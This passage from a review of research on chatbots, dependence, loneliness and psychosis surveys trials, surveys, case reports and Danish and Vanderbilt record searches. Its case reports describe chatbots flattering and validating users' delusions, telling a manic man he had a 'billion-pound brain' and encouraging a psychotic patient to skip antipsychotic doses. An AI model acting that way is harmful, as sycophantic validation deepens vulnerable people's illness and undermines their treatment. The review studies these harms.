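That is a probability of 89%, and she reached it by reasoning soundly from true statements. Her only mistake was to treat the three facts as a fair sample. Kartik Chandra and colleagues developed this idea into a full mathematical model in 2026. They found that even a perfectly rational user could spiral into a false belief. Neither stopping the chatbot from inventing facts nor warning the user that it might be sycophantic removed the danger.

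### An experiment that would separate the two

Mehta and colleagues write that the decisive experiment, which would manipulate a chatbot's behaviour towards people at risk of delusions, would be unethical. Researchers could still separate adding from repeating in healthy adults. They could recruit people with an ordinary suspicion about their own lives, such as that a friend is avoiding them, and randomly assign them to one of four chatbots:

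| | No new reason | One new reason for the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't say whether it agrees** | Restates what the person wrote | Restates it and adds a possible reason |
| **Agrees** | Restates it and says the person is probably right | Does all three |

Participants would rate how sure they were of their suspicion before the conversation, straight afterwards and a week later. At the end they would explain the suspicion to an interviewer, who would note whether they included the chatbot's reason. If chatbots only repeat people's beliefs, all four groups should end up equally sure and participants should forget the new reasons. If new content matters most, the groups in the right-hand column should be surer than those in the left, whether or not the chatbot agreed. Higher ratings in the bottom row than in the top would mean that agreement alone is enough to make people surer.

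Since each comparison uses everyone in the study, about 800 people would be enough to detect a small effect (d = 0.2). Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants that the chatbot's reasons were made up for the experiment. Adding a fifth group that writes in a notebook would test whether putting a suspicion into words makes people surer of it even without a reply.

Researchers could learn more from the existing chat logs of people who have been delusional. They could list the main claims in each delusion and identify whether the user or the chatbot stated each one first. They could then check whether users repeated the chatbot's claims days later, in new conversations where the chatbot had not brought them up.

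Researchers could also use the dates on which developers replace one model with another, which are unrelated to any one user's health. If many users sent fewer delusional messages in the week after a less agreeable model arrived, their illness alone would be unlikely to explain the change. The comparison would have to include people who switched back to the old model or left for another company's chatbot, because they may have held the strongest beliefs.

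## Does use create dependence?

Researchers have used the word "dependence" for different kinds of attachment. For example, someone who goes back to an old model after its replacement arrives may believe what it told them, miss it as they would a friend, or just dislike change. In their studies, researchers have asked whether people feel sad when a conversation ends, whether they take their problems to the chatbot and act on its advice, whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they see less of other people.

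These signs don't always appear together. A woman who checks every work email with a chatbot relies on it heavily, but if it vanished she would mostly lose time. A man who talks to one for ten minutes before bed might grieve its loss, even though he has never had trouble stopping after ten minutes.

### What the scales measure

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use and finds no agreed meaning for the main terms. Some studies treat dependence and addiction as the same thing, while another reserves "addiction" for severe damage to a person's health and social life. One study that set out to measure reliance was about emotional bonds, and one on problematic use was about cheating at university. In studies of emotional dependence, people who scored high also tended to be lonely and to be anxious in their relationships.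 Almost all the studies were surveys, most of which questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the loneliness or the dependence came first.

On the Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence Scale, people rate eight statements from 1 to 7, covering trust in the chatbot's answers, compulsive checking and difficulty functioning without it. No score marks the point at which use becomes a disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) gave a Spanish version to 200 students in Paraguay. Answers to the eight statements agreed well with one another, which suggests that the scale measures one thing, but this doesn't show that the thing is harmful. Scores had no significant link with depressive symptoms, and a small link with anxiety disappeared once the researchers adjusted for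 differences such as age and field of study.

The wording is also a problem for people who are unwell. Someone with severe depression may report difficulty functioning without a chatbot because depression makes it hard to function, with or without one.

Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argued in 2025 that people are not becoming "AIholic", and questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid condition. They objected that researchers have borrowed criteria from older addictions without showing that heavy ChatGPT use does comparable damage. People can still become attached to a chatbot, or lose touch with friends because of one, without having an addiction.

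### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the most widely reported trial, which 981 people completed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with an engaging voice for four weeks. They also randomly assigned them to have personal conversations, impersonal conversations or conversations about anything they liked. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

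The trial became known for a different result, which Moen (2026) reports in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an evidence summary published by an app maker. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so something else could have caused both the heavier use and the loneliness. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the trial. A man whose wife left him in the second week, for example, would be lonelier by the end of the month and would also have more evenings to fill with a chatbot.

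Participants used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day on average, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, and nobody averaged as much as half an hour a day. Such light use makes it less likely that the chatbot itself caused much loneliness, but the trial can't show what several hours a day would do. It also can't show whether having a chatbot creates dependence, because everyone in the trial had one. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, the researchers would probably have missed a difference smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

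OpenAI staff also analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. According to Moen, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less. OpenAI has separately estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. If dependence is concentrated in so few people, it will barely affect an average across all users. But the usage analysis has the same weakness as the trial, because having fewer friends may lead people to use a chatbot more.

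### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

The best evidence that design affects attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. They wanted to vary the chatbot's relationship-seeking by degrees, as a drug trial varies the dose.

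While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in these numbers, v, that makes the model invite a personal bond more strongly. They then added a multiple of it to the model's internal state, h:

new h = h + λv

The model is warmest at λ = 1, behaves as usual at 0, and is cold and formal at −1. Users can often override a written instruction through conversation, but a change to the model's internal numbers is much harder to override this way.

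The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

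Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. At the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking models and grew to like the distant ones.

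Sadness when conversations ended, by contrast, rose by almost 2 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking models. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the model.

The effects of warmth and of subject matter were quite different, as these averages over the trial show:

| Rating, in points out of 100 | Relationship-seeking model compared with distant one | Emotional topics compared with politics |
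|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Talking about feelings increased reliance about three times as much as a warm manner did, and the gap between emotional and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of this may come from the questions used to measure reliance, which covered whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. Someone who has been debating government policy has less reason to do either. This explains why there is a gap better than it explains why the gap grew.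 The result suggests that making a chatbot more formal would remove only some of the reliance among people who use it to examine their lives.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked below maximum warmth, at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28, so making such a model somewhat warmer would move it towards the setting that produced the most attachment. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on most measures, although people noticed that it remembered them.

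To check the questionnaires against behaviour, the researchers let people stay longer to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies that about 28% said goodbye in that case. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness at the end of conversations, so politeness may not have been their only reason.

Kirk and colleagues found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, and they see this as a sign of dependence forming. The figure is not a count of dependent people. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated (0.68 × 0.41). The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, and for every 11 when people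 also discussed emotional matters instead of politics.

This attachment brought no measurable gain in wellbeing. Relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood after a conversation, but the lift shrank over the month, and by the end the models had made no difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Those who discussed politics had improved relative to people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed their feelings had not changed. The researchers therefore suspect that emotional conversations failed to help more than that they did direct harm, though people were not randomly assigned to the different trials. They add that they were imitating a general-purpose chatbot and that models trained for therapy might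 do better.

Using a relationship-seeking model for four weeks also moved people about 5 points towards believing that AI is conscious. Most still thought it wasn't, but the same belief appeared in about half of the chat histories that Moore and colleagues studied. Conversations in those histories also lasted longer after declarations of affection.

### Adding personal conversations and taking AI away

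To measure the effect of chatbot use, researchers have to compare people who use a chatbot with people who use it less or not at all. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

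The people who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group. They ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family. They also rated the conversations as pleasant, so enjoying a conversation is a poor guide to whether it helps.

In an experiment this large, an effect can be statistically clear and still be tiny. The smallest difference that a trial with n people in each of two groups will usually detect, in standard deviations, is about:

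2.8 × √(2 / n)

Fréget and colleagues expected about 4,000 people in each group to finish, according to their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), which would let the study reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If loneliness rose by that much, about 52% of the people talking to a chatbot would be lonelier than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the conversations had no effect. The results all point the same way, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect could still be small.

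Before the trial, the researchers had suggested that daily conversations might help people organise their worries and leave them calmer and readier to see friends. They had also suggested that the conversations might keep people's attention on problems, encourage rumination and take the place of friends. The results fit these harmful effects better. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances and leave a person "slightly less inclined to go out". The researchers can't check this because they did not collect the conversations.

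The control group also did no daily reflection, so some of the harm might come from dwelling on one's problems rather than from the chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the opposite experiment. They recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then used software to block more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people face to face, felt better supported and spent no less time working. Two weeks after they got AI back, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

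These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A chatbot may therefore reduce contact with other people even if nobody confides in it, for example when someone asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap instead of ringing their brother. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping. The benefit didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used AI, which gives little support to the idea that heavy daily use caused the loneliness in the MIT trial.

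In the experiment, people who had to go without AI showed no significant change in emotional state, which is evidence against strong dependence in typical users. But the trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who couldn't bear to stop would probably have refused.

Taken together, the French and American experiments are better evidence that chatbots displace other people than that users can't stop.

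### Chatbots compared with journals and strangers

Chatbots do better in experiments that measure loneliness straight after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested companion chatbots, and Moen summarises the findings from the later published version. A session of about 15 minutes reduced loneliness as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube. In a week-long study that 922 people completed, loneliness was significantly lower after the chatbot than in the control condition on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how well the chatbot performed.

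Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which almost 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A chatbot may well comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later.

In a two-week experiment at the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues studied 296 students in their first term, when many people are looking for friends. Each day, students either messaged a supportive chatbot called Sam, messaged a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a brief journal entry. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the researchers' summary.

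UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam, a chatbot, than after journaling. But after two weeks, only the students who had messaged another person were less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who messaged a fellow student and 2% among those who used the chatbot or a journal, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the students did. Li suspects that people also need the chance to give something back.

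Students who had been messaging another student were the most likely to continue after the study ended, followed by those using the chatbot, Sam, and then those keeping a one-sentence journal. Continuing to use Sam is therefore not in itself a sign of dependence, since students were even more likely to keep messaging a stranger, which people wouldn't call an addiction.

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, measured dependence directly. Fifty-two students in Singapore spent five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and another five writing a journal, at least five minutes each time. Half did the journal first. Ho and colleagues predicted greater dependence after the week with ChatGPT, but they report significant increases in how empathetic and alive the technology seemed, not in dependence.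 Students also had higher self-esteem after the week of journaling.

This result rules out very little. With 52 people who each tried both conditions, an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations would often go undetected. The researchers also excluded people who didn't follow the instructions, which could have removed anyone who kept using ChatGPT during the journaling week. Twenty-five minutes is also a short time for dependence to develop.

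### Which comes first, isolation or use?

Surveys can follow people for much longer than most experiments. Daniel Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults over a year, in four English-speaking countries according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). They tested whether loneliness predicted more chatbot use later, and whether chatbot use predicted more loneliness later.

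Folk and Dunn found signs that people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, and that people who increased such use went on to feel more emotionally isolated. However, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Moen notes that the analyses were exploratory and that Folk and Dunn urge caution.

Knowing whether chatbot use or loneliness came first helps, but something else that happens between two surveys can still cause both. Suppose a woman becomes depressed in the spring. She stops answering her friends and starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings, and by the autumn she feels lonely. Her survey answers would show chatbot use followed by loneliness, even if the depression had caused both.

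A study of 1,200 Chinese college students, which Moen also describes, suggests that the effect depends on how much support a person has from other people. The researchers surveyed the students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they were also more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted loneliness later. The benefit was significant only among students who already had strong support from other people. If the finding holds elsewhere, chatbots do the least for those most likely to turn to them for lack of other support.

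One-off surveys can't establish whether chatbot use or distress came first. For example, CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre, found that 23% of people under 40 had used AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner, and that such use was linked to distress and loneliness.

SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles concludes that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect to confiding in a friend. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of research on Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, treats the same pattern as a correlation. That reading is safer, because a miserable person without friends has more to confide and fewer people to confide in.

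### When a model disappears

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was known for its warmth and, by then, for its sycophancy. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. The essay *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Human Connection* describes users' dismay at losing what they saw as a particular personality and a unique thinking companion. It compares these users to owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO, who mourned when their machines broke down.

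OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because only subscribers could choose it.

The protest over GPT-4o shows that users wanted it back, but not why. Some had built it into their work or preferred its prose. Others had spent a year telling it about their lives. Saved notes could give GPT-5 the facts they had shared, but couldn't make it reply the way GPT-4o had. This second group fits the idea of dependence better, but online posts don't show how large it was or how long the distress lasted.

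Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study went without any AI assistant for two weeks and felt no worse on average. That seems hard to reconcile with users' grief over losing a single model, but the participants had agreed to stop and knew when they would get AI back. Most had also been using it for practical tasks, so they had less of a relationship to lose. The average could also hide a few people who felt worse.

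The way a model says goodbye may also affect how people feel. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A company retiring a warm model might therefore cause less distress by announcing a date and letting people end their conversations than by switching it off overnight.

Dependence and delusion can also reinforce each other. Someone who thinks a model is a person can see a routine software update as a death. Moore and colleagues' logs include the case of a man who wanted revenge because he believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend.

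### The missing patients

None of the experiments on dependence and loneliness described here recruited people because they had psychosis, mania or depression, though their general samples will have included a few such people. If 3% of Kirk and colleagues' four-week participants had ever experienced psychosis, that would be about 60 people, most of them probably well at the time. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare lonelier people with less lonely ones, but not to compare people by psychiatric history.

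The measures might also be misleading in these groups. Depression makes most activities less enjoyable, so a depressed person may enjoy a chatbot less each week while needing comfort more. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, this would look like dependence forming, although the illness could explain it. Heavier chatbot use and fewer friends can likewise be symptoms of mania or emerging psychosis.

Researchers could test this most safely by reducing use instead of adding it. They could recruit people through clinics who have depression or are recovering from psychosis or mania, and who already have personal conversations with a chatbot on most days. For three months, half would be limited to 20 minutes a day, with no access at night, and the rest would carry on as usual. Both groups would need the same amount of contact with clinic staff, since extra attention could account for any benefit. The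 researchers would then follow everyone for another three months without limits.

Chat records would show who kept to the limit and who opened a second account to get round it, and would be better evidence of lost control than a questionnaire. Phones could record sleep. Interviewers who didn't know which group a person was in would ask about symptoms and time spent with other people. By the earlier formula, 175 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in loneliness or symptoms. To detect a fall in relapse from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group.

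If chatbot use creates a need for more, people whose use was limited should find it easier to use the chatbot less even after the limit ends, and should have kept up more of their friendships. If the illness drives the use, conversations should grow longer after sleep and mood have begun to change, and shorter as the person recovers, with or without a limit. Both explanations could be true of the same person. A limit might also take away a comfort that someone needs, so staff would have to be able to lift it at once.

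People often can't give informed consent during a manic or psychotic episode, so researchers would have to ask them while they are well whether the limit and the monitoring may continue if they fall ill again.

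## Psychosis and mania: case reports and health records

Most of what doctors know about chatbots and psychosis comes from patients who were already ill when someone first asked about their chatbot use. A case report can give the order of events, and sometimes the chatbot's words, but it can't show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. Hospital records cover far more patients, but in much less detail.

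### Ms. A and her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, after on-call work left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She knew how language models work and had no history of psychosis or mania. She was taking venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant for ADHD.

She began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday questions and partly to learn whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night giving ChatGPT details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging.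 As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors paused the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

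Her doctors had the chat logs, so they did not have to rely on her memory. She came up with the idea of an AI brother, but ChatGPT supplied the online traces, the resurrection tools and the reassurance. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped the delusion form and was not just the subject of it, as a television might be.

Three months later she became psychotic again, with the same belief about her brother and a new one that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. The circumstances had partly changed:

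| | First admission | Second admission |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | On-call work, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant and antidepressant | Taking both | Taking both again |
| Antipsychotic | Not taking one | Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped it |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o, which encouraged the delusion | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |

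Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which suggests that lost sleep, the drugs and her own vulnerability could be enough to cause delusions. The encouragement may still have mattered the first time, because an old delusion may come back more easily than a new one forms. They think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis.

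### A manic episode after psychedelic drugs

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms at a recreational event. He also took more of the same drug in liquid form, as well as ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He became euphoric, approached strangers and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. Shah and Morrin had a transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o, which began in the days after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department.

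He said he was using ChatGPT for "post-psychedelic integration", which usually means fitting a drug experience into ordinary life. The conversation mostly amplified the experience. ChatGPT told him that he had completed the first level of enlightenment and, when he asked whether he could become a billionaire, that he had a "billion-pound brain". It also gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep, to keep his job until he had a plan and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

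At one point he asked ChatGPT what mania was. It replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". His question was an attempt at reality testing, but ChatGPT treated it as proof that he was well. People can keep some insight during mania and may well wonder about it.

In the emergency department, doctors prescribed him olanzapine, an antipsychotic that also treats mania. He refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. They detained him under the Mental Health Act, and on the ward he accepted the drug. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He was mildly manic again when he later entered a private hospital, where he stopped taking olanzapine and still recovered.

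Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man had stopped taking drugs, caught up on sleep, started medication and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped him most. The transcript shows no sign that he asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, though he may have asked in another chat.

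He later wrote that he had come to trust the chatbot after years of using AI at home and at work, and had ignored his family, friends and doctors. When he put the same prompt to a different model, it suggested seeing a doctor. But a single prompt to a new model is an easier test than a conversation that has already run for days.

### A patient whose treatment was failing

The third patient, a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety, believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports that he had hardly improved after six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone. His parents had noticed that he was becoming secretive and spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

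A peer-support worker gained the patient's trust and learned that he called the chatbot "Noah" and considered it the only person who understood him. When he worried about his medication, the chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors had been judging the drug's effects while he was not taking it regularly.

They switched him to monthly injections, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take the drug. He also agreed to limit his chatbot use and joined an in-person group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months he became less certain of his delusions and grew disappointed with Noah for misleading him. His condition closely tracked how regularly he took the injections, which suggests that the missed doses had caused much of the harm.

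Palaniyappan and Krishnadas say the chatbot probably contributed to the missed doses, but accept that he may also have skipped them because he didn't think he was ill. Many people with psychosis stop their medication for that reason with no chatbot involved. The paper quotes no transcript, so it is hard to judge how much Noah led him and how much it followed his lead.

For both men, the chatbot's clearest effect was on treatment, because a refused prescription or a skipped dose is easier to trace than a gradual change in belief. Stopping antipsychotics is known to increase the risk of relapse, so a chatbot could worsen a psychotic illness without adding to the delusion.

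Drugs or lost sleep often complicate these cases. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe another patient who had AI-associated psychosis and drug-induced psychosis at the same time. Doctors also tend to publish unusual cases, so a handful of reports can't establish what a typical case looks like.

### 185 reports of harm

A larger but less detailed collection comes from the Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the 19 chat histories discussed earlier. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports sent through the group's website, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 clearly involved delusions, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 people, 39 had been hospitalised.

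Overall, 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses, so this figure doesn't show that most of these people had been well. Among users reporting their own experience, 55% had an earlier diagnosis, though only 8% had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder.

Among people who gave a date, most said the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The timing is consistent with these changes having done harm, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and the survey opened that August, when recent events would have been easiest to remember. Morrin and colleagues treat the reports as an early warning, not as evidence of cause or of how common the problem is.

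### The Danish records

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of patient records led by Østergaard, the psychiatrist who warned in 2023 about chatbots and delusions. His team searched 10.7 million clinical notes from 53,974 patients who had used psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

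The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had possibly come to harm. The possible harm involved delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. Mania and several other problems each involved fewer than five patients, and Danish privacy rules prevented the team from giving exact numbers for these.

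The definition of harm was broad. It included patients who had delusions about a chatbot and patients who used one for compulsive checking or counting calories. In some cases the chatbot may have been the subject of a delusion or a tool the patient used, without making the illness worse.

The team also found 32 patients who had used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their condition, relieve loneliness or talk through problems. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. The ratio of 38 to 32 does not give the odds of harm, because a nurse has more reason to record that ChatGPT told a patient something alarming than that it helped with a practical task.

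### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their records after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The search covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026).

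The researchers kept the 73 patients who had a diagnosis involving psychosis and whose notes mentioned AI. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the symptoms of 28. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

To describe what the chatbot had done, the researchers used four roles that the psychiatrist John Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux had proposed, as Harvard Gazette reports. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, gives the definitions and counts:

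| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in someone who was well | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the person over many exchanges | 1 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |

*'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) lists the single co-author case as unclassified. The roles also overlap. Ms. A's chatbot could be a catalyst because she had never been psychotic before, a co-author because it supplied parts of the story, and an object because she thought it was testing her. None of the roles quite fits a chatbot that persuades someone to skip medication. Nobody has yet validated the scheme in clinical use, so the large share of cases classed as amplifiers partly depends on how the raters handled cases like these.

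Seventeen of the 28 affected patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 neutral users (18%) and eight of the 28 people with delusions about AI but no recorded use (29%). Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce.

The raters identified a chatbot as the catalyst in only three cases across the whole group, so they attributed at most three of the 17 first episodes to a chatbot. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot will give them answers when their beliefs may not yet be fixed.

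Another possible explanation for the gap is that doctors interview first-episode patients for longer, as Lee notes, and so are more likely to hear about a chatbot. But longer interviews should also have turned up more first-episode patients among the neutral users, and they were rare. The interviews could still explain part of the gap if doctors looking for the cause of a new illness recorded worrying chatbot use but left out harmless use, such as asking for recipes.

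Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period was about 23 of the 40 months covered, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. Sycophancy could explain the excess, but so could the growth in chatbot use or the news reports of 2025, which gave doctors a reason to ask about chatbots.

### Mania

Mania differs from other psychotic states because one of its main symptoms, a reduced need for sleep, can also help to bring it on. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* describes a proposal by Wehr and colleagues that the various triggers of mania all work by reducing sleep. Mania then reduces sleep further, so an episode could sustain itself once it had begun. A chatbot that kept someone awake could start or speed up this process.

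The evidence linking disturbed sleep to mania is fairly good. In 17 studies of the period before a manic episode, disturbed sleep was the most consistent early sign, with a typical frequency of 77%. Doctors sometimes treat bipolar depression by keeping patients awake, and *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* puts the risk of this triggering mania or its milder form at 5% to 10%. Antidepressants carry a similar risk, and Ms. A was taking one each time she fell ill. But the best-known study to follow patients forward in time found that lost sleep predicted depressive symptoms over six months, not mania.

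It is much less clear whether chatbots cause people to lose sleep in the first place. The drugs could explain the sleeplessness of the man who took mushrooms. Ms. A spent her second sleepless night with the chatbot, but she was already badly short of sleep and might not have slept anyway.

The speed of chatbots' replies is another concern. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard compares a chatbot's effect on mania to emotion contagion, in which one person catches another's mood. A friend who caught some of a manic person's excitement at midnight would probably be tired by 2 a.m., but a chatbot would still reply as quickly as before.

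A chatbot can also do much of the work that a grandiose project requires. The man who wanted to spread his spiritual message received promotional and branding suggestions, much like the pitch ChatGPT wrote for Østergaard, though his transcript also contains advice not to leave his job. Someone writing their own pitch might lose interest halfway through, or show a draft to a friend who talks them out of the project. If a chatbot gives them a finished plan, they could resign or spend their savings before their mood comes down. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

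Few cases of mania have been reported. In Morrin and colleagues' collection, raters found it in 16 of the 185 reports. It appeared in 12% of accounts from relatives and friends and 5% of users' own accounts. Relatives may recognise mania sooner than the person who has it, though they may also report only the more dramatic cases. The Danish team found fewer than five patients with mania, hypomania or a mixed state. The Vanderbilt search included only patients with a diagnosis involving psychosis, so it would have missed those who had mania without psychosis.

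### OpenAI's weekly estimates

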